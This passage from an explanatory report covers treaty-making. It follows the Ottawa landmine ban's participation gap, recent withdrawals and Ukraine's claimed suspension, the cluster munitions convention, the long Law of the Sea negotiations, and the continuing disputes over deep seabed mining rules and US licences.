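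Because the United States did not join the treaty, its allies had to decide whether they could fight beside troops that used mines or let the United States move mines across their territory. When Canada ratified the treaty, it declared that merely taking part in a UN operation with such troops would not count as assisting them.

It also left American policy to each president. Barack Obama limited mine use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm, describes this as an apparent reversal of an American export moratorium dating from 1992. The harm was smaller in other respects, since the United States was still one of the three largest donors to clearance and related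 work in 2024, although it had never joined. Even if delegates had granted every exception, the US Senate could still have refused to approve the treaty.

### Use, stockpiles and casualties

The treaty's clearest effect has been on stockpiles. Landmine Monitor reports that 94 parties have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines, though these figures depend largely on what governments report. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines, in 2008 and 2010 respectively, and still have stocks.

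Clearance has been slower. The parties released about 1,115 square kilometres of contaminated land in 2024, four-fifths of it through surveys rather than physical clearance. They had hoped to finish clearance everywhere by 2025. Of the 32 countries that still had clearance deadlines that year, 26 had been working on clearance for twenty years or more.

Few governments now use anti-personnel mines. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, Landmine Monitor found extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders, and growing indications of use by Ukraine. It still listed twelve states outside the treaty as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Most states outside the treaty do not seem to use mines, possibly because the ban has made them less acceptable, but many of these countries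 have also not been at war. Armed groups used mines in ten countries that are parties to the treaty, which has little direct influence over such groups.

Casualties appear to have fallen sharply since the 1990s, but the figures are hard to compare. In 1997 the UN refugee agency estimated that mines killed or maimed more than 20,000 people a year. Researchers recorded 6,279 casualties in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The 1997 figure was a rough estimate, while the recent totals count only recorded cases and include people injured by other unexploded weapons. In 2024 manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, the most since 2011, and improvised mines caused 2,077.

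Much of the harm now happens in countries that haven't joined the treaty. Two of them, Myanmar and Syria, accounted for half of the world's casualties in 2025, with 1,891 and 1,602 respectively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria the main cause was civilians returning to land contaminated with explosives during the civil war. Joining the treaty would not have removed those explosives immediately, but it would have obliged the government to clear the mines among them.

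### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

No state left the treaty during its first 26 years in force. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Under the six-month rule, the Baltic states' notices took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five governments cited the security situation since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

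Some of the departing states already plan to produce mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That would be more than a quarter of the number that all parties have destroyed since the treaty began. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

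Three countries have joined in the same period. The Marshall Islands ratified in March 2025, Tonga acceded that June, and Lebanon acceded on 1 May 2026. Lebanon's obligations began on 1 November, according to *Lebanon joins the Ottawa Treaty*, an announcement by the mine-clearance charity HI. The treaty had 166 parties on 1 December 2025, before any of the withdrawals took effect. Five departures and Lebanon's accession have since brought the total to 162. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China and India.

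Ukraine's government announced in 2025 that it intended to leave the treaty, but it cannot complete a withdrawal until its war ends. It argues that it can suspend the treaty in the meantime. Landmine Monitor rejects that argument, and its 2026 report accuses Ukraine of making and using mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones.

The history of the negotiations also counts against Ukraine's argument. Austria's first draft stated that the treaty applied in wartime. Delegates removed the clause only because they considered it unnecessary in a treaty whose parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use mines. In Oslo they rejected an exception for emergencies, and several states failed to win a right to make reservations for periods of armed conflict. Some governments had wanted no right of withdrawal, because a state would be most tempted to leave when it was at war. The wartime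 limit on withdrawal was a compromise with them. It has kept Ukraine legally bound but has not stopped the country from using mines.

The withdrawals might suggest that the drafters sacrificed durability for speed. They finished quickly in part because they went ahead without Russia, which borders all five of the states that left. These states had given up a weapon that their most likely opponent kept. A treaty that also bound Russia would have given them more reason to stay.

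But there is little sign that a slower negotiation would have bound Russia. In the CCW talks, Russia had sought up to fifteen years just to make its scattered mines self-destruct. More time under the consensus rule would probably have produced stricter regulations at best, not a ban. The five governments became parties between 2003 and 2012, long after the text was finished. Finland had been only an observer in Oslo, where it asked for much more time to destroy its stocks, and Poland waited fifteen years between signing and ratifying. These delays suggest that, well before 2022, the five already had doubts about giving up mines.

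A neighbour's war does not necessarily break a treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has remained a party, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. Russia's war in Ukraine put severe pressure on the treaty, but governments responded differently depending on how much they thought they needed mines. The treaty's weakness was its participation gap, which the Ottawa method accepted in order to get a complete ban. Accepting that gap also made the process fast.

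### Cluster munitions, 2007 to 2008

Norway used the method again for cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that open in the air and scatter many smaller explosives. Some of the smaller explosives fail to explode on landing and later injure civilians, much as mines do. States at a CCW conference in November 2006 could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited interested governments to Oslo the following February. Forty-six of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Delegates adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, about fifteen months after the Oslo meeting. States signed it in Oslo that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

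As with mines, the organisers began after a consensus negotiation failed, set a deadline and worked with a campaign coalition. The second success makes it less likely that the mine ban resulted from unusual luck or one foreign minister's initiative, though the first treaty's example must have made the second easier. Campaigners have since proposed the same approach for autonomous weapons.

The convention has a similar participation gap. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine stayed out. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties from these weapons in 2025, one of the worst years on record. At least 927 of those casualties were in Ukraine, where both armies have used the weapons.

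## Negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention, 1967 to 1982

The Law of the Sea conference dealt with every use of the oceans at once and tried to keep every state in. The organisers of the mine and cluster munitions bans saved time by dealing with one type of weapon each and going ahead without the states that disagreed.

### What the conferences of 1958 and 1960 left open

From the seventeenth century, most governments accepted that the sea was free to everyone beyond a narrow belt along each coast. A coastal state controls this belt, called the territorial sea, almost as fully as its land. The belt was traditionally three nautical miles wide, probably because that was the range of an eighteenth-century cannon.

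The rule began to break down in 1945, when President Truman claimed the oil, gas and minerals of the American continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast. According to a United Nations history (1998), other governments soon followed. Hoping to limit foreign fishing, Chile and Peru claimed rights out to 200 miles in 1947, and Ecuador did the same in 1950. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and others widened their territorial seas to twelve miles.

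The UN held its first Law of the Sea conference in Geneva in 1958. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had already written draft articles, and delegates needed only about nine weeks to adopt four conventions, on the territorial sea, the continental shelf, the high seas and fishing. But they could not agree how wide the territorial sea or coastal fishing zones should be. A second conference met for six weeks in 1960 to settle only those two questions, but it failed to reach agreement on either.

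Another weakness of the 1958 conventions was that they defined the continental shelf as the seabed out to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the depth of the water allowed exploitation. Better equipment would therefore move the boundary outwards, and coastal states might eventually have divided up the whole ocean floor. Most newly independent states also stayed out of the conventions (Treves, 2008, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*). The number of independent states had doubled in the decade before 1967, and many of the new ones distrusted the existing rules. They cared at least as much about fish and minerals as about freedom of navigation.

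Technology made these gaps more urgent. Offshore wells produced less than a million tons of oil in 1954 and close to 400 million by the late 1960s. Koh (1983), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, writes that a few developed countries built factory ships with electronic tracking gear, which led to overfishing in some areas. Koh, a Singaporean diplomat who presided over the last part of the conference, also mentions supertankers and nuclear-armed submarines. Companies were also prospecting for manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The crew of HMS Challenger, a British research ship, had hauled up the first known nodules in 1874, but their potential as ore became clear only in the 1950s.

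When the third conference opened in 1973, only 25 states still kept to a three-mile territorial sea. Sixty-six claimed twelve miles, 15 claimed between four and ten, and eight claimed 200.

### Pardo's proposal and the Seabed Committee

In early 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a conference limited to the related questions of the territorial sea's width, straits, overflight and fisheries. A speech at the UN on 1 November by Arvid Pardo, the Maltese ambassador, led to much broader negotiations. Pardo warned that military rivalry, pollution and conflicting legal claims were spreading across the oceans. He called for "an effective international regime" over the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and wanted its mineral wealth to be the common heritage of mankind.

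That December the General Assembly set up a committee of 36 states to study the subject. It met three times in 1968 and reported that it needed more time, so the assembly replaced it with a committee of 42, known as the Seabed Committee. In December 1969 the assembly asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments wanted a conference. On 17 December 1970 it decided to hold one in 1973. The same day it adopted a declaration of principles that made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind. No state could claim sovereignty over this area, and nobody was to exploit it except under a generally agreed treaty.

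Pardo's original proposal concerned only the seabed, but three years of preparation produced a mandate for a general code of the law of the sea. The conference's agenda also included the territorial sea, straits, fishing, pollution and scientific research, because the assembly considered the problems of the oceans "closely interrelated". Treves attributes this expansion to the new states' demands for coastal resources, growing concern about pollution and the need for rules on marine research.

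The Seabed Committee, which grew to 91 members, then spent 1971 to 1973 preparing for the conference. In a lecture outline, *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, Koh is critical of the decision to give this work to such a large body, with meetings open to all, instead of to the International Law Commission or another small group of experts. The committee's report ran to several volumes but contained no basic draft. An expert draft would probably have saved time on wording, but it would have been less likely to settle the main disputes, because the delegates of 1958 had one and still could not agree on the territorial sea.

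Some governments could see that wide coastal claims would leave less seabed for the common heritage. In 1972, Singapore's representative, S. Jayakumar, asked the General Assembly to request a study of this effect, according to Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies (IPS). The coastal states tried to block his resolution with an amendment but lost the vote, though they were more successful at the conference.

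### Eleven sessions

The table follows the conference's Final Act, the formal record that the United Nations (1982) published.

| Session | Dates | Place | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–15 December 1973 | New York | Officers and committees |
| 2 | 20 June–29 August 1974 | Caracas | Rules of procedure, no agreed text |
| 3 | 17 March–9 May 1975 | Geneva | First negotiating text |
| 4 | 15 March–7 May 1976 | New York | Revised text |
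| 5 | 2 August–17 September 1976 | New York | Revised text on settling disputes |
| 6 | 23 May–15 July 1977 | New York | One composite text on all subjects |
| 7 | 28 March–19 May and 21 August–15 September 1978 | Geneva, New York | Seven groups on the hardest issues |
| 8 | 19 March–27 April and 19 July–24 August 1979 | Geneva, New York | First revision of the composite text |
| 9 | 3 March–4 April and 28 July–29 August 1980 | New York, Geneva | Second revision, then an informal draft convention |
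| 10 | 9 March–16 April and 3–28 August 1981 | New York, Geneva | Official draft convention |
| 11 | 8 March–30 April 1982 | New York | Adoption |

Delegates returned for three days in September 1982 to approve drafting changes. The convention opened for signature at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December, the date some accounts give for its adoption.

The sessions up to the vote lasted about ninety weeks in total, roughly a fifth of the time between the conference's opening and the convention's adoption. Between sessions, informal groups met and a drafting committee held five additional meetings of three to seven weeks each, partly to make sure the text had the same meaning in six languages. Governments also needed time to study new drafts and change their delegates' instructions. Still, the conference might have finished sooner if it had met more often, as only the 1974 session lasted longer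 than eight weeks.

The number of participants was another obstacle. McWhinney, in *The Codifying Conference as an Instrument of International Law-Making*, reports that about 5,000 delegates and observers from 148 states went to Caracas. Over the whole conference, 160 states took part according to a UN procedural history, or 164 according to Koh. Some, such as Papua New Guinea and Suriname, became independent while the conference was under way.

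### Consensus, chairmen's texts and small groups

Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister who led one of the informal groups, later lectured on how the conference worked. Evensen (1986), in *Working methods and procedures in the Third United Nations Conference*, names consensus, the package deal and the "gentleman's agreement" on voting as the three cornerstones of its procedure. The gentleman's agreement made voting slow and difficult. Before delegates could decide that they had exhausted all efforts at consensus, there was a cooling-off period in which the president tried to broker an agreement. He also had to give two days' notice of a vote. According to Koh, delegates did not vote on any matter of substance until the last day. Buzan, in *Negotiating by Consensus*, calls the conference a major international experiment in making decisions by consensus.

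But delegates could not reach consensus without a draft, and the Caracas session did not produce one. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes six weeks of deadlock at the next session, in Geneva in 1975, after which delegates asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write a single text. One committee dealt with the deep seabed, one with the traditional law of the sea, and one with the environment, research and technology. The conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, added a text on settling disputes.

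The chairmen could choose among the existing proposals or write their own. Their texts did not commit any government, but they changed the starting point of the talks. Delegations now had to propose changes to particular articles, and a clause usually stayed in if few of them wanted to change it. Lake doubted at the time that the session had much improved the prospects for a convention. He was right that the text was not yet an agreement, but it became the basis for all later drafts. Austria's drafts for the mine ban served a similar purpose, although Austria finished the first one before the formal negotiations started.

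In 1977 Amerasinghe, the conference president, worked with the committee chairmen and two other officers, a group known as the Collegium, to combine the separate texts into one. In the accompanying United Nations memorandum, he drew attention to issues that he considered indispensable to the package and that still needed intensive negotiation. From 1978 the Collegium could revise the text only with widespread and substantial support. This rule prevented delegates from repeatedly reopening clauses that most of them accepted, but it also protected some choices the chairmen had made on their own authority.

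Most of the bargaining took place in small groups, many of which cut across the usual political blocs. Koh lists thirteen interest groups. Coastal states formed one, and landlocked states and those with little access to the sea formed another. Both included rich and poor countries. States beside straits, archipelagos, and countries with broad continental shelves, whom delegates called "margineers", also had their own groups. The United States and the Soviet Union belonged to the same group, along with Britain, France and Japan. These alliances allowed compromises that a debate between East and West, or between rich and poor countries, might not have produced, but they also gave a chairman many more interests to satisfy.

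The conference officially opposed small negotiating groups because no delegation wanted to be left out. Koh got around this when he chaired one of the seven groups set up in 1978. He held an open meeting of about 140 delegations, an expert meeting of about thirty, and a final negotiation between the United States and three developing countries, Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan, which represented the rest. Delegations left out of such groups were more willing to tolerate them because the results went back to the full conference.

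### Passage through straits and wider coastal zones

Navies and coastal resources provide the clearest example of how the package worked. Under a three-mile limit, any strait more than six miles wide has a strip of high seas down the middle, which ships, submarines and aircraft of all countries can use freely. A twelve-mile limit removes this strip from every strait up to 24 miles wide. The Strait of Gibraltar is eight miles wide, Bab el Mandeb 14, Malacca 20 and Hormuz 21, so all four would have lost their strip of high seas. According to the United Nations history, so would more than 100 straits in total.

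The major naval powers had therefore held on to three miles, though most states wanted twelve. The naval powers would accept the wider limit only if their forces could still pass through the straits. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on free passage, as on the high seas. The states beside the straits offered "innocent passage", the ordinary right of foreign ships to cross a territorial sea if they do not threaten the coastal state. The naval powers rejected this because submarines in innocent passage have to surface and show their flag, and aircraft have no right to fly over.

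Delegates created a new right, transit passage. Ships and aircraft may go through a strait without interference, but they must not delay, threaten the states on either side, or stop except in distress. They must also follow international rules on safety and pollution. The strait otherwise remains part of the coastal states' territorial sea. With this right in place, the naval powers could accept a twelve-mile territorial sea.

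Negotiators also had to reconcile navigation with claims to fish and oil. Some coastal states, the "territorialists", wanted a territorial sea of 200 miles, which would have given them control over foreign warships across much of the ocean. Others, the "zonists", wanted only the resources. The convention adopted the zonists' idea as the exclusive economic zone, which in effect separated resource rights from navigation rights and gave each side the one it valued more. Out to 200 miles, the coastal state has the rights to fish, oil, gas and other resources, while other countries keep the freedom to sail, fly over and lay cables.

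A similar compromise helped Indonesia and the Philippines. They could enclose the waters between their islands as their own, but other countries' ships and aircraft kept a right of passage along sea lanes. Countries with broad continental shelves could claim the seabed beyond 200 miles, in many cases up to 350, provided they shared some of the revenue from mining or drilling there. A commission of experts would examine their claims.

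The United States, France and the Soviet Union had long coastlines and gained some of the largest economic zones, which made the bargain easier for these naval powers. Countries with distant-water fishing fleets gave up much more, and so did landlocked states, which received a right of access to the sea and a share of whatever fish their coastal neighbours could not catch. The zones also reduced the value of the common heritage by putting about 87 per cent of known and estimated offshore oil and gas, and almost 99 per cent of the world's fisheries, under national control. *How one Maltese diplomat gave the world the law of the sea*, from Malta's foreign ministry, reports that Pardo later came to believe the convention had failed to give developing countries the benefits he had intended.

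### Early agreement on 200 miles, late disagreement on mining

The principle of a 200-mile zone in which coastal states would control resources was one of the first major points of agreement. It already had strong support when the conference began. The oil embargo after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had just made offshore reserves more valuable, and fish stocks were under growing pressure. According to Koh, coastal states argued that 99 per cent of the world's catch came from within 200 miles, and that they would manage it better than fleets with no lasting stake in any one place. Their argument was partly self-interested, but the existing rules had done little to prevent overfishing.

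While the convention was still being negotiated, coastal states continued to claim resource zones of up to 200 miles and to enforce them against foreign boats. Between 1974 and 1979 there were about twenty fishing disputes, including those between Iceland and Britain. The draft texts gave these claims a common form, so the negotiations influenced what governments did long before there was a treaty. But the early claims probably also made the rest of the package harder to complete. A coastal state that could take its zone anyway had less reason to make concessions on other issues, though it still wanted other countries to recognise its claim.

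Several other questions remained open much longer. The landlocked states wanted more access to fish, and neighbouring countries disagreed over whether to draw sea boundaries at an equal distance from both coasts or according to broader principles of fairness. The outer edge of the continental shelf was hard to agree on because countries' geology differed so much. In August 1980, delegates were still agreeing on a special method for certain unusual formations.

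Seabed mining took the longest to negotiate. Industrialised countries wanted an international authority to license private companies, while developing countries wanted a public enterprise to do the mining for everyone. Negotiators agreed to allow both, in what became Part XI of the convention, but kept arguing about the terms. The chairmen of three of the seven negotiating groups from 1978 later helped lead a working group of 21 on seabed mining, with ten members from developing countries, ten from industrialised countries, and China.

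A change of government in the United States caused the final delay. Amerasinghe died in December 1980, and by the time Koh succeeded him in March 1981, Ronald Reagan had become the American president. Reagan's administration changed the American position on Part XI. Treves writes that by then there was consensus on most of the draft's provisions, and that the differences that proved irreconcilable all concerned the seabed. If the conference had ended a year earlier, the United States might have supported the text, although the Senate would still have had to approve the convention.

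In August 1981 delegates made the draft official and declared that the next session would be the last for making decisions. They set aside its first three weeks for the remaining disputes. On 29 March 1982 the seabed committee's chairman wrote in the United Nations' *Report of the Chairman of the First Committee* (1982) that the existing negotiations clearly had to end. When the disputes continued, delegates turned to voting. They rejected a few amendments and adopted the convention on 30 April, with two delegations not taking part. Koh found it ironic that the United States, which had always insisted on consensus, asked for the recorded vote and was one of only four states to vote against the convention. On the first day it was open for signature, 117 states signed.

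### Whether separate treaties would have been faster

Some critics in the mid-1970s expected the conference to fail and thought negotiating the whole law of the sea at once was a major error. They argued that delegates had repeatedly postponed difficult decisions, and that coastal states had gained control of the developing countries' coalition at the expense of its landlocked members. The conference did not fail, but the criticism of the package deal is harder to dismiss. Koh himself gives the 25-item agenda and the decision to write a single convention as two reasons why the conference took so long. States that agreed on the 200-mile zone could not adopt it separately while they were still arguing about seabed nodules.

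The usual defence of negotiating all the issues together is that governments had already tried handling them separately. States could choose which of the four 1958 conventions to join, and many new states joined none. The 1960 conference dealt with only two closely related questions and still failed. A writer in the United Nations magazine notes that negotiators in the 1970s had both failures in mind. When states negotiate only the width of the territorial sea, a naval power that accepts a wider limit gets nothing in return. Adding straits and economic zones to the negotiations made it possible to compensate both sides.

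This is a good argument for linking those subjects, but not necessarily all 25. It also relies heavily on 1960, when there were fewer independent states and much less offshore drilling. By 1973 a large majority of coastal states wanted at least twelve miles, so even a narrow conference might have done better than in 1960. The American and Soviet proposal of early 1967 would have covered the main elements of the later bargain (the territorial sea, straits, overflight and fisheries) but not the deep seabed. Judging by the record of the final sessions, a treaty on those subjects could probably have been ready before 1982.

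Enough states might not have agreed to negotiate a separate treaty that left out seabed mining. The General Assembly had first taken up the oceans because of the seabed, and for many developing countries a share in its minerals was the main attraction of the negotiations. If the naval powers had secured rights of passage first, they would have had less reason to compromise on mining later. Developing countries therefore had a good reason to negotiate the subjects together, even though this delayed rules they already supported.

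The package was also partly based on a mistaken forecast. In the 1970s governments believed that commercial mining of the deep seabed was imminent, but by 1998, according to the UN's own history, its prospects had greatly receded. Delegates had spent many of their last sessions negotiating how to divide the profits of an industry that did not yet exist. With better information about costs and metal prices, they might have kept only the principle of common heritage in the convention and left the detailed mining rules to a later agreement.

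## Seabed mining and high-seas biodiversity after 1982

The main obstacle to the Law of the Sea Convention after 1982 was Part XI, its rules on seabed mining. Most industrialised countries stayed out of the convention for twelve years because of these rules, even though no company was mining the deep seabed. The United States has never joined.

### What Part XI required

Part XI set up the International Seabed Authority, and every party to the convention is a member. The Authority has an assembly of all members, a 36-member council that makes executive decisions, and a secretariat in Jamaica. A company could mine the international seabed only under a contract with the Authority.

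The Authority was also to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Under the parallel system, a private company applying for a contract had to propose an area large enough for two mines of similar value. The Authority would let the company mine one part and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country. The parties to the convention would finance the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees.

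If the Enterprise could not buy the equipment it needed on the open market, mining companies had to sell it their own technology on fair commercial terms. To protect countries with mines on land, Part XI limited how much nickel could come from the seabed, using a formula based on growth in world demand. It also set an annual fee of a million dollars per contract, payable even before mining began. Fifteen years after commercial production started, a conference would review the whole system. If its members could not agree within five years, they could adopt amendments that would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them.

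### The American refusal and the rival licences

On 9 July 1982 Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the convention. In January he had objected to the production limits, which he thought would discourage mining, and to the compulsory sale of private technology. He also wanted the United States to have a say in the Authority that matched its economic interests, but Part XI did not guarantee it a seat on the council. The amendment clause was perhaps the hardest for any American president to accept, because it could have bound the country to changes that the Senate had never approved.

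Reagan had few complaints about the rest of the convention. In March 1983 he claimed a 200-mile exclusive economic zone and said that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea. The package deal was supposed to prevent governments from picking out the parts they liked. But according to the United Nations history of the convention, some of its provisions apply to all states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of governments. *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining* (Pecoraro and Shah, 2026) cites the lawyer Bernard Oxman, who thought that everything in the convention except the rules on seabed mining and the settlement of disputes was already customary law. The United States could therefore rely on the rules it wanted without accepting Part XI.

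Britain and West Germany abstained in the vote of April 1982 and did not sign the treaty either. Several industrialised countries passed their own mining laws and agreed to recognise one another's licences. Congress passed the American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980 and intended it only as an interim measure while the treaty talks continued. According to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, issued four exploration licences in 1984. The holders gave up two of them in the 1990s, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still has the other two.

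Meanwhile, a commission preparing for the Authority registered seven "pioneer investors": China, France, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and a consortium called Interoceanmetal. Each received exclusive rights to explore a site, but not to mine it. France and Japan had also passed national laws on seabed mining, so they had a claim under whichever system survived.

### The agreement of 1994

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal consultations to find terms on which the industrialised countries would join the Convention. Both sides had less reason to hold out than in 1982, because the metals in the nodules looked much less profitable and many governments that had favoured public enterprises were turning to market economics.

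On 16 November 1993 Guyana became the sixtieth state to join the convention, so the convention would enter into force a year later, whatever happened in the consultations. Nearly all of the sixty were developing countries. Without a deal, they would have had to pay for the Authority themselves, and the industrialised countries would have faced an Authority operating under rules they had rejected. The approaching date probably helped both sides to settle. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt an agreement that rewrote Part XI.

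| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Its own mine, with finance from the parties | Joint ventures at first, with no duty on the parties to finance a mine |
| Technology | Compulsory sale in some circumstances | Purchase on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Output | Ceiling on nickel | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Payments | Detailed rates and a fixed annual fee | Rates similar to those for mining on land, to be decided later |
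| Council | No guaranteed American seat | A seat for the largest economy, and a power for groups of members with particular interests to block decisions |
| Amendments after review | Binding on all once three-quarters ratified | Special procedure abolished |

The negotiators described the 1994 agreement as implementing Part XI, which let them avoid the convention's formal amendment procedure. The agreement nevertheless overrides the original text wherever the two conflict. Any state that ratifies the convention now also accepts the agreement. Most governments applied the agreement provisionally from 16 November 1994, when the convention entered into force, and it took full effect on 28 July 1996.

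Developing countries generally supported the change, although it took away much of what they had won in 1982. The United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records* (1994) show that Mexico, the third state to ratify the original convention, said it was satisfied with the result. Australia's delegate predicted in the same debate that the agreement would make universal participation possible. Most industrialised countries did join, including Germany in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997.

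The United States signed the agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate together with the convention in October 1994. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. The agreement had resolved most of Reagan's objections, including the one about amendments, but approval requires two-thirds of the senators, and enough of them to block it still disliked giving an international body power over American companies. Four years of renegotiation therefore brought in most of the countries that had stayed out, but not the United States, whose objections had done most to shape the new terms.

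### An industry that did not arrive

The negotiators of the 1970s had good evidence of the nodules. By 1974 it was well established that nodules covered more than 1.35 million square miles of the Pacific floor between Mexico and Hawaii, known as the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

The cost of recovering the nodules was much less certain. They lie about five kilometres down, where a mining ship cannot anchor. The United Nations history describes several methods engineers tried. A continuous line of buckets brought up too few nodules, and remotely operated vehicles cost too much. Suction through a long pipe looked more practical, but the pipe might snap or the collecting machine might get stuck. Separating the metals on shore was likely to be the most expensive stage. Commercial mining of the deep seabed has still not begun, more than forty years after delegates adopted rules for it.

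Part XI is good evidence against writing detailed economic terms for an industry that does not yet exist. The nickel ceiling, the fees and the plan for financing the Enterprise all depended on guesses about costs and prices, and negotiators abandoned them in 1994 before anyone had used them. In the meantime, these clauses kept industrialised countries out of a convention they otherwise mostly accepted.

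The case against agreeing on basic principles in advance is weaker. The General Assembly agreed on the common heritage principle in only three years, and the principle survived the 1994 rewriting. Agreement was probably easier because no country had a working seabed mine to defend, whereas many had stocks of landmines. But negotiating early did not make governments generous, since they fought over the nodules as though the profits were certain.

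The type of rule also matters. The protocol on blinding lasers, like Part XI, was adopted before its technology was in general use, but its drafters only had to define what states were giving up. The drafters of Part XI had to predict how a future industry would work in order to share out its profits.

An institution set up early can respond to concerns that its founders did not have. The dispute of the 1970s was mainly about who would profit from mining, but many governments are now asking whether mining should happen at all. More than 90 per cent of the known species in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone are new to science, according to Pecoraro and Shah, and most deep-sea species remain undescribed. In 2012 the Authority closed nine areas of the zone to exploration and mining, and it added four more in 2021. Companies with exploration contracts must collect data on the condition of the seabed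 before they disturb it. Without the Authority, they would have had less reason to do this work before mining began. It is harder to say whether Part XI has prevented any mining, because the costs alone could explain why nobody has started.

### The mining code and Nauru's deadline

The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001. Thirty-one are in force, held by 22 contractors and covering about 1.5 million square kilometres. Commercial mining needs further regulations, usually called the mining code, which the Authority's council must adopt by consensus.

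The negotiators of 1994 foresaw that the council might delay these regulations indefinitely, so they included a two-year clause. A country whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask for the regulations, and the council must then complete them within two years. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application. Nauru invoked the clause in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

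The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Lawyers disagree about whether the council would then have had to approve an application, but no company has submitted one to the Authority. Nauru's deadline had much less effect than Canada's deadline for the landmine ban, because any member of the council could block the code.

Delegates have made some progress since then. In 2025 the council finished its second reading of 107 draft regulations, but IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* reports that the text still had many brackets around wording that delegates had not agreed. At a nine-day meeting early in 2026, delegates discussed 29 of the 32 outstanding issues, according to *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*, a report on the trade site Ocean Mining Intel. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that the Authority's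 annual session ended in July without an agreed code.

Some of the disagreements are about money. Most members favour a royalty based on the value of the metals, at rates under discussion that range from 2 per cent to 70 per cent, while others want a share of the profits. Governments also have to decide whether to divide the Authority's income among themselves or put it into a global fund for purposes such as disease eradication. Pecoraro and Shah cite research suggesting that if members divided the income, more than half of them would receive less than $50,000 a year in the medium term. These sums are small for such a long negotiation, but the royalty matters much more to the companies.

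Another reason for the delay is that some governments do not want mining to begin. More than 45 support a moratorium or a pause until scientists better understand its environmental effects. Since companies cannot get a mining contract without either a code or a decision under the two-year clause, slow negotiations have partly the same effect as a moratorium. The time spent on the code is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the Authority could finish it if all its members wanted it.

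### American licences outside the Authority

In March 2025 The Metals Company turned to the United States, announcing that it would seek permits under the 1980 act. On 24 April President Trump ordered federal agencies to issue such permits faster, and the company's newly created American subsidiary applied soon afterwards.

In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that companies could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The subsidiary submitted the first combined application the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of this area overlaps sites that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold under contracts with the Authority.

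NOAA has not yet authorised any mining. It has certified one of the company's applications, for exploration only, meaning that it considers the plans adequate and the company capable of carrying them out. Two conservation groups sued NOAA over this on 30 September 2026. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), one of the groups complained that the agency had not released the relevant documents for public review.

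The combined application was still pending in November, when Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) gave mid-December as the expected date of a decision on certification. If NOAA certifies the application, it will then prepare an environmental impact statement and invite more public comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company expects to complete the process by the end of March 2027.

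Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría found that at least seven had sent NOAA about a dozen applications since April 2025, nine of which appeared to be active. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, American licences and applications cover about half as much area as the international community has designated for mining. Some overlap with areas that the Authority has reserved for developing countries.

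The American government argues that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this. Part XI does not bind the United States as a treaty, so the dispute depends largely on whether it has become customary law.

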